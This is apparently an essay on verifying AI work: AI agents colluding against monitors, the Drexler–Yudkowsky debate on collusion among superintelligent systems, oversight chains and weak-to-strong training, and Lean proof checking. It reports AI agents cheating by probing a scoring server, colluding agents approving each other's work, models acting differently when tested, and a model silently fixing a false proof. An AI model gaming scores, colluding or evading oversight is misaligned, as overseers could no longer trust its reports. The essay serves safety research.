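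The rise in the judge's ratings may overstate how much plotting there was. A rating of 2 on one of the scales meant coordination that could be normal cooperation, and half a point is a small increase. A second channel also gives two agents more room to talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. There was some evidence that the channel affected the agents' actions too. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini with 50 runs instead of 10, the channel increased the pair's advantage. But they had picked that model because it already looked like a strong case, so the result needs repeating.

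The failure to follow through is only mildly reassuring, because agents that talk about favouring each other and then choose badly may lack the skill to do better. A monitor that read only the agents' messages would have flagged pairs that did no measurable harm. In the log experiments it could have missed the problem, because the agents came to approve each other's work without having to agree on anything. Reading the private channel is still worthwhile, since Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing it significantly reduced collusion, as did verifying agents' claims when a colluding pair was spreading false ones.

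### Could much smarter systems be kept from cooperating?

Researchers have argued for years about what systems far more capable than people would do, and experiments on today's models can't settle the question. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed using such systems to check one another, and restated the case in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. If the proposal works, people could get trustworthy answers from systems they have no reason to trust individually. The usual objection is that the systems would collude against their users.

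According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion should be fragile if it needs many participants who differ in training and goals and can exchange little information. It also helps if each participant makes one-off decisions, sees little of what the others do, and lacks their knowledge of the wider situation. Most importantly, collusion should fail if even one participant refuses to cooperate. Developers have other reasons to create most of these conditions. Competing systems produce better proposals, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results.

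The log experiments offer some support for the point about one-off decisions. The agents ran the same model and worked together repeatedly in pairs, and each remembered how earlier verdicts had turned out. In the first episode, before they had any shared history, they all followed the rule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejects the whole approach. In the 2015 Arbital essay *On heterogeneous objectives*, Paul Christiano quotes Yudkowsky's advice that anyone who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to manage it with two or more. Christiano considered this view an important mistake. In a reply to Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it is hubris for people to think they can stop them.

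That argument assumes that all the systems gain from cooperating. Suppose two systems can either expose each other, after which people switch both off, or cooperate and have an equal chance of getting their own way. Each system values getting its way at 1 and being switched off at 0. If it is indifferent to the other's goal, cooperating is worth 0.5 on average and exposing the other is worth 0. Cooperation loses its advantage only if the goals are exact opposites, so that the other's success is worth −1 and the average is 0. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that systems with quite different goals would still have reason to cooperate. He doubts that developers could create exactly opposed goals, because current training gives them too little control over a system's goals.

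However, people could change these payoffs. One participant in the exchange pointed out that people might keep a system that tells the truth and switch off the ones that lied. If there were 20 systems, each would then be safer speaking up unless it could count on the other 19 to stay silent.

Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each would work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People couldn't take part because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough to make a credible bargain with them.

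Drexler argues that deception is risky when the systems differ, because a system that can infer that others exist should also infer that some of them are unlike it and have the job of finding fault with its work. Copies are harder to deal with, since identical systems in the same position will make the same choice. Drexler accepts this and says that users should sometimes treat any number of copies as a single source of information.

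Suppose each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a flaw. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 90%, the same as for one critic. Yudkowsky in effect expects very capable systems to behave like copies even when they are not copies, because each can predict what the others will do.

A single defector also has to be believed. One honest critic out of 20 is enough if it points to a specific flaw that people can confirm. If no one can judge the work, people see one system disagreeing with 19 others and can't tell whether it has exposed collusion or made a mistake. Drexler's proposal is therefore most convincing for work that people could check once someone showed them where to look.

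The two also disagree about who has to prove what. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. To dismiss the approach altogether, critics would have to show that every arrangement fails, which Drexler says "calls for something like a theorem, not handwaving". Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof either way. He grants that some possible group of 20 very capable systems would include a defector, but asks whether developers' actual training methods would produce such a group. Another participant similarly argued that a developer choosing between approaches needs to know how likely each is to work, not just whether it could. Drexler agreed that developers have to weigh such considerations.

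Yudkowsky conceded that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what such systems could do to stop a stronger one built a few months later. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could still excel at limited tasks such as engineering design, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to prepare before stronger systems arrived. He also stressed that, according to the original argument, collusion is fragile even among very intelligent systems if the conditions are right.

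A participant in a later discussion of Drexler's ideas found it convincing that a large, carefully designed group of systems could make collusion very unlikely. But they agreed with Yudkowsky that in a two-player game without such constraints, such as a debate, collusion probably becomes close to certain as the systems become more capable.

This view seems the most plausible of the three, though it rests on judgement rather than evidence. If it is right, the most common ways of using AI verifiers are also the most vulnerable to collusion. Developers typically pair one generator with one verifier, often from the same family, and use them together many times. Debate and questioning a prover also require long exchanges between the two systems, which makes it hard to restrict their communication. Clearing the verifier's memory between cases is easier, and would at least remove the shared history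 that led the agents in the log experiments to stop checking.

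## Can weak trusted models vouch for successively stronger ones?

A model too weak to deceive its users can't deliberately collude with the generator, which makes it an attractive verifier, but it may also be too weak to check the most capable systems. One proposed solution is a chain in which the trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. With enough links, a model that people have good reason to trust could indirectly vouch for one far beyond its ability to assess.

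Researchers call this bootstrapping, or nested scalable oversight. A single wrong approval can make every later approval unreliable, because an untrustworthy model then decides which models to approve. The mistake may also be hard to undo. Bodkin and colleagues note that flaws in AI research that end up in a trained model may be undetectable, and that fixing them means retraining the model.

### Grounds for trusting the first model

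Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the most detailed published arguments that a model is too weak to deceive. Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. In its view, a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled people and also understood what it is and what surroundings it is operating in, which is called situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on test tasks suggested that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

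*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), based on about four person-months of work by six outside reviewers, praises the safety case's clear structure but disputes its claim that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Ordinary controls failed even though nobody had hidden anything. A verifier that is unable to scheme could approve a change like that by mistake, so showing that a model can't deceive is only part of showing that it can be relied on.

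The reviewers also point out that the argument depends on models lacking abilities that developers are working to give them, since situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful. A developer can get around this by keeping an old model as the first link, because its abilities stay fixed, but the gap in ability between it and the newest model then grows with every generation.

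An inability to deceive can justify trust only in the first model in the chain, or the first few. Past some point the models will be able to deceive, and the only reason to trust them will be that an earlier model approved them.

A verifier also has to be both weak enough to trust and strong enough to check other models' work, and these requirements are in tension. To find a flaw that someone has hidden in a program, a verifier has to think of ways to hide one, which takes much of the same skill as hiding it. If the ability to deceive and the ability to catch deception always rose together, no model could be both too weak to deceive and able to catch deception.

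### Rating overseers and evaders separately

Engels and colleagues tested how closely the two abilities are linked. In their 2025 study of oversight chains, language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from evading it. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the evader $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

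$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

They expected skill at each game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. In the oversight games, skill often rose at different rates for the two roles. Debate judges improved with general ability, while the debaters trying to persuade them did not. When models hid malicious changes in programs, the evaders improved faster than the overseers, mainly because more capable models wrote more changes that worked. A working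 change was no more likely to escape notice if a stronger model had written it.

So a model can be better at checking than at deceiving, at least in these games. The size of that advantage largely determines whether a chain can work.

### Why extra steps help and then hurt

Suppose the model that people want to use is 400 points above the trusted model in general ability, and that every point of general ability adds one point to both skills. Suppose also that any model is rated 300 points higher as an overseer than as an evader. If the chain divides a gap of $\Delta$ points into $n$ equal steps, and the overseer's advantage is $A$, every step has the same chance of success and the whole chain succeeds with probability

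$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

| Steps | Success of each step | Success of the chain | Success of the chain with no overseer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 2% |
| 8 | 81% | 18% | 0.1% |

In a single step, the evader is 400 points more capable and the overseer has an advantage of 300, so the overseer is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a model only 200 points more capable than itself, so it is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time. The chance of winning both steps is 41%.

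Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but with diminishing returns. Even against a model no more capable than itself, an overseer with a 300-point advantage wins only 85% of the time. Each extra step therefore adds at least a 15% chance of failure, and beyond two steps this added risk outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

Without the advantage, every overseer faces a higher-rated opponent and is more likely to lose than win, however small the step. Splitting the gap into smaller steps therefore only adds more such contests.

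Chains look far better when the advantage is large. With a gap of 1,600 points and an advantage of 1,200, the formula gives a 9% chance of success for one step and 96% for four. Even then, smaller steps help only up to a point. Engels and colleagues show that as the advantage grows without limit, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

### Estimates for the four games

The researchers then used the slopes they had measured to estimate how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

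| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall as the gap widens, and Engels and colleagues report that they quickly approach zero beyond about 1,000 points.

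The estimates depend on extrapolation. The weakest and strongest models tested were only 274 points apart, so at least one end of a 400-point chain lies outside the data. They also depend on the assumption that neither evasion skill nor oversight skill levels off. The estimates would be too low if evasion leveled off first, and too high if oversight did. The models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody knows whether the same slopes hold for the far more capable systems of late 2026.

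Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In the two-step example, this gives 41%. If both steps tended to succeed together, perhaps because one method of checking works at every level, the chain could succeed up to 64% of the time. If they tended to fail on different occasions, it could succeed as little as 28% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so their results don't show which is closer to the truth.

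The games also differ from real oversight in ways that could make the estimates too low or too high. The evaders were instructed to evade, so the figures describe chains in which every new model tries to get past its overseer. Suppose instead that one new model in ten is deceptive, independently at each step, and that the overseer catches 64% of the deceptive models and approves every honest one. In a two-step chain, both steps would then go right 93% of the time.

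However, a chain of overseers requires more than each overseer winning its game. The calculation treats a model that loses to its overseer as fit to oversee the next one. In practice, a developer who catches a deceptive model still lacks a trustworthy one for that role, and has to retrain the model or build another. Retraining it against the verifier that caught it may teach it to avoid being caught.

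A chain also has to keep growing as developers build stronger models. If each new generation carries a 5% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below one half after 14 generations. Engels and colleagues therefore compare oversight with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set numerical limits on the risk of an accident. None of their estimates comes close to meeting such limits, though they hope better-designed games would favour the overseer more.

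### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak model can help make a stronger one trustworthy by providing labels to train it, as well as by checking it. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, strong models trained on weaker models' labels outperformed those weaker models. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. If it worked reliably, a chain of models could still end in a trustworthy one even if some of the early models made mistakes.

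Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct answers} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

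If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and that copy.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks.

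But the students also copied their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, and when the gap in ability was large, too much training made them worse. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

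Results were much worse on the task closest to an AI verifier's job, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On this task, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which the weak model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved results on chess puzzles, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the chatbot replies. In chess, students had learned well from teachers slightly weaker than themselves and badly from much weaker ones, so smaller steps could help. On the other tasks, a larger gap did not reduce the share recovered. As in the oversight games, dividing the gap helps only if it makes each step sufficiently easier.

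The experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be when people are the weak teachers. The strong models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which already included work at the level they were supposed to reach. A superhuman model would have no such examples. It would probably also contain detailed information about how people judge things, and might learn to predict their verdicts, including their mistakes, instead of giving its own best answer.

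A strong student model can also be confidently wrong where its weak teacher is uncertain. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) calls this "blind-spot deception", although an honest model could make the same errors. The study found that these errors were most closely associated with high variance in the strong model, which could serve as an early warning.

### Giving the problem to AI researchers

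In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. They used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own computing environment and a suggested direction. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR score. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

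Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of choosing the better of two chat replies, which is much like the task that gave Burns and colleagues trouble. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which had access to the researchers' code, reached 0.97 after five days. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

Most of their methods were simple and intuitive, but the researchers described some as alien. One of these ranked the training examples by how well the teacher's labels fitted the student's internal representations of the data, and kept the top half. A label scored well if, for instance, examples that the student represented similarly had the same label. This method reached 0.75.

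The score of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data, and some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Results on new tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, which is still twice the best human-tuned result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's regular training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea, with a crude way of reading the model's preferences, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale.

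The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they could do so because they understood the methods and had the correct answers.

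*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on. These methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is useful evidence that a fix for a smaller model can also work on a larger one, but only for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

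Wen and colleagues hope that if agents find a weak-to-strong method that works across many measurable tasks, developers could use it to train models on tasks that have no clear score, such as judging a research plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that training on tasks people can supervise and hoping the result carries over requires a prediction about how the model will generalise, which nobody can test directly on the tasks that matter. If the prediction were too optimistic, a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. The agents' second-best method worked on mathematics but failed on code, which gives some reason for caution.

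### What experts expect as models improve

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied whether people will be able to keep overseeing AI systems as they improve. For its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities about auditing models, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. These tasks are less demanding than supervising superhuman systems, which chains are meant to make possible.

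Current oversight methods mostly work well, according to UK AISI's summary of findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. In a personal comment, Taylor judged that when today's models deliberately misbehave, their overseers can usually catch them. But the methods depend on features of current models that may not last, and the report lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. The replacements under development aren't yet mature enough to compensate if that happens.

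Today's models often reason in readable text before they act, so a weaker verifier in the chain can follow a plan that it could not have inferred from the actions alone. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in hidden internal states will replace these models, and about whether watching a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about how much can be learned from scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so passing a test is a weaker reason to promote a model to overseer.

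Many experts thought that training models to be honest about their own behaviour could become a central part of oversight, but they were divided on whether honesty learned in training would last in real use. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which features of their models each safety argument relies on and forecast how long those features will last. Developers don't routinely track many of these features now, so a safety argument could stop being valid without anyone noticing.

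## Which checks fail differently from the generator?

A calculator catches a model's arithmetic error regardless of how the model reasons or whether it recognises that it is being tested. Most of the checks described so far use another language model, which may share the generator's errors. Other checks differ from the generator in more than the model used, and the list below ranks them roughly by what they change, from least to most independent.

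| What differs from the generator | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | Slips that the model makes on some attempts only | Errors that the model makes every time |
| Another prompt | Errors due to the original wording, or to not looking for mistakes | Errors due to gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Another model family | Errors peculiar to one developer's training | Errors from training data that developers have in common |
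| Other evidence | Errors that a file, record or measurement contradicts | Errors in the evidence, and claims that nobody looks up |
| A check that is not a language model | Nearly all errors of the kind it calculates | Errors in what people ask it to check |

The first three rows differ less than one might hope. Rewording the prompt barely helped Kohli's panel, and changing the model only partly reduced the overlap in Scarinci and colleagues' panel. The order is also only a rule of thumb, because a model from another family may have information that the available files don't contain, and a program that tests the wrong thing is useless.

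### The same model with more to go on

Checking with different evidence can help even when the same model generates and checks the output. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long office tasks, such as writing legal memos, building financial spreadsheets and fixing code. Either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times, then checked its own attempts without reference answers.

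The researchers first examined what can be learned from ten attempts alone, using 1,692 claims from Opus's work on banking, consulting and legal tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value or all left the item out, they were wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right on 74% of the claims, but the most common value was right on only 47%. A majority vote would therefore discard a correct value on about a quarter of the disputed claims, and it could not correct errors that all ten attempts shared.

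VeriHarness runs the model in two separate contexts. In one, the model finds claims on which the drafts differ and checks the competing values against the source files. In the other, it takes claims that all the drafts share, works out how each might be wrong, and looks for evidence against it. A fresh copy of the model then reads both sets of findings, picks the best draft, revises it, and marks any claim that the evidence couldn't settle. The model can also consult 18 sets of instructions, called skills, which describe common faults and how to check for them.

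In the researchers' example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two drafts give $100 million, from a preliminary version of the report, and one gives $120 million. The first job shows that the final report replaced the preliminary one, and the second shows that the currency is euros. None of the drafts contains the corrected answer, €120 million.

| Average score on five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
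|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Model picks an attempt, with the same files and tools but no set procedure or skills | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks an attempt and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, according to the graders | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Access to the files and tools accounts for only about half of the improvement from picking a better attempt. In further tests with Opus, removing the skills lowered the final score from 56.1 to 53.8, and doing both jobs in one context lowered it to 55.3.

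Some of the graders were language models, and on one benchmark the grader was Opus itself, so a grader might share the verifier's mistakes. But scores also rose by 4 to 5 points on a spreadsheet benchmark that recalculates each workbook and compares the cells with a reference copy.

VeriHarness was much less effective against shared errors. About 70% of the shared errors that survived the second job did so because the model had tested a correct intermediate result and the mistake came in a later step. Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge that shared blind spots can persist when nobody examines a required claim or when the evidence can't settle it.

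The model can learn where else to look. Opus read graders' feedback on its failures in a set of practice tasks and used it to write new skills. On separate tasks, a skill library that Opus built from scratch raised its score by 11.0 points on the banking, consulting and legal benchmark and 5.7 points on the spreadsheet benchmark, compared with having no skills. On both benchmarks, it learned not to treat a recalculation that matches the drafts as confirmation. But this learning relied on graders that had reference answers or experts' marking criteria, and nobody can supply those for work that no person can judge.

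### Calculation and tests

A computer algebra system evaluates formulas by fixed rules, so it shares no training data with the generator. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used one to check a model's equations while the model was still writing. A program picks out each equation, substitutes sample numbers for any variables, and compares the two sides. If they differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a note giving the two values, and lets the model continue. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

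On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, these checks raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6 to 7% more text. Accuracy improved only among the answers in which the program found a fault. Depending on the model, the program could find a fault in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without checking, and correction fixed 21% to 51% of those. The program could detect no error in the other wrong answers, perhaps because the model had made its mistake in words.

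A pass means the two sides agree at the values tried, which is good evidence but not proof. The program can also reject a valid step. For example, $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ is false when $x$ is −2, but true in a problem that allows only positive numbers. More importantly, the program checks each equation without reference to the question, so if a model has to calculate three years of interest and calculates only two, all its equations can still be correct. Elimelech and colleagues accept that a solution can pass every such check and still answer the wrong question, take a bad approach or rest on false assumptions.

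They suggest training models to write more of their reasoning in a form that a program can check. That would widen coverage, but developers would have to be careful about rewarding passed checks, since a model could avoid failures by keeping its difficult steps in prose.

Running a program shows what it does, regardless of any model's judgment, but only on the inputs tested. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Tests can also repeat the generator's mistake. Suppose a discount is for people aged 65 and over, and a model misreads this as "over 65" when writing the program. If the same model writes the tests from the same misreading, they will treat full price as correct for a 65-year-old, and the faulty program will pass.

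A mathematical proof can cover every input. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI system that rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression library. After the new version passed the library's tests, the system proved that compressing and then decompressing any data up to a chosen size limit returns the original. A pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so it is still useful to test whether files get smaller.

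Testing a program on random inputs can also find faults that a proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that random inputs to a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof depended on that software being correct.

### How a program checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an AI system would write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, because an even number is twice some whole number. It would then rewrite $2m + 2n$ as $2(m+n)$, which is also twice a whole number. Lean checks that a known rule permits each step.

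1. A person or an AI system writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, and defines any terms that Lean's library lacks.
2. The generator writes a proof. It can find the proof in any way, including by guessing, because the later steps don't depend on how it did so.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences.
4. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks each inference against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any of them fails.
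5. The user lists the axioms that the proof relies on. Three are standard, and any others may be unproved assumptions or gaps.
6. If the proof comes from an untrusted source, a tool called Comparator builds it in isolation and confirms that it proves the statement in the user's own file.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. When all the steps are followed, persuasive writing doesn't help a proof pass, and the fourth step still catches a reasoning error that every language model would miss.

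OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform, published on 24 November 2026, shows what this can achieve. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), has needed about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. The result concerns circuits in which each operation, or gate, forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. OpenAI proved that the smallest number of gates satisfies

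$$c\,N\sqrt{\log N} \;\le\; \text{gates} \;\le\; C_\varepsilon\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $c$ and $C_\varepsilon$ don't depend on $N$. So the FFT is not optimal in this model, and no method can do much better than $N\sqrt{\log N}$.

Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the Lean files cover both bounds but leave out a corollary about multiplying polynomials. Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on a single Apple computer in about four hours. Ikesan found no gaps or extra axioms, and the check rejected a test version of the statement that had the exponent 1/3 instead of 1/2. The rebuild used Lean's standard kernel, so it would have missed any error that the kernel lets through.

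Nobody had to follow the 41-page paper to do this, but someone had to read the statement, which Maier says is short and matches the paper. Readers also need to recognize that the theorem doesn't imply anyone can build a faster MRI scanner. It counts gates and ignores the time spent moving data, which makes up most of the running time in practice. For a million samples, the saving would be at most a factor of four or five, before allowing for constants that nobody has worked out.

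### What the formal statement leaves to people

A mistake in a formal statement is dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove. Often, though, a mistake does no harm, because it makes the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version can't be proved, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

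Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a formal statement that resembles Goldbach's conjecture but does not express it. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one normally gives zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0. Because of this, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy Karazoupis's statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof because the statement is true as written, so a seventh would not have detected the mismatch with the conjecture.

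Such mismatches also arise by accident. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean changed the meaning. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its AI system to leave a proof unfinished rather than weaken the statement.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Lean code came with 290 of the results, but Xena reports that the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

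Checking a theorem's formal statement can itself become too much work. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports that nobody is known to claim to have checked them all carefully. An AI verifier could compare the definitions with the textbooks, but it might make the same errors as the AI system that wrote the definitions.

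A checked theorem also doesn't show that the written argument published with it is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof and asked for that proof in Lean. The model fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof. They also found that a bound in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is stronger than the corresponding bound in the Lean code. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but someone who reuses its stronger bound can't rely on the Lean check.

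This matters most when a user translates an argument into Lean to find its errors. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the system had fixed the student's mistake because the step would not compile otherwise. Even a perfect proof checker can then miss the mistake, because it checks only the translation.

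### Can the proof checker be wrong?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, that passed Lean's kernel because of a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it, but because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of it was adapted from the kernel's code. Writing a checker separately at least means that a bad proof has to get past two different bugs.

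Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical of second checkers, noting no known case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. A search with OpenAI's help soon found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This partly answers the objection, though the bugs came from a deliberate search and not from anyone's real proof.

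Since October, Lean has shipped with several checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under heavy human supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A second version of con-leche, in another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs the first. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check November's AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

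With several current checkers, then, errors in the theorem statement are much more likely than errors in the checking. If 5 of every 100 accepted theorems don't mean what their users think, a better kernel can't raise the reliable share above 95%.

### Work with no external check

Nobody can write a Lean statement for "this is the right strategy", or for questions of ethics and research judgement. Suppose an AI system advises a health service to close a small maternity ward and expand a larger one. A verifier can recalculate the savings, look up the number of births and confirm the legal requirements. But the decision also depends on whether the staff will agree to move, which is a forecast, and on whether better care for most families justifies longer journeys for some, which is a moral question.

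A model from another family can give a second opinion on those parts, and earlier measurements roughly indicate its value. If two equally accurate models' errors have correlation $\rho$, together they are worth $2/(1+\rho)$ independent votes. Scarinci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 for product labels, at which the second model adds about half a vote. At the correlations of roughly 0.65 for rating résumés and 0.77 for forecasts, it adds about a fifth and an eighth of a vote, respectively. Strategy is probably more like forecasting than like labelling products. These estimates of the added vote may be somewhat low, because some of the measured correlation does not reflect avoidable mistakes.

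Moral questions have no outcome to measure errors against. Developers train their models on much the same text and towards similar goals, so agreement between models may reflect little more than that training.

Research judgement is easier to check externally than strategy, because someone can often run a small experiment. Some models did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals, while models from the same families did very well at designing experiments once they could see the results. A small trial can also help test a strategy, but it may take years and won't show what would have happened otherwise.

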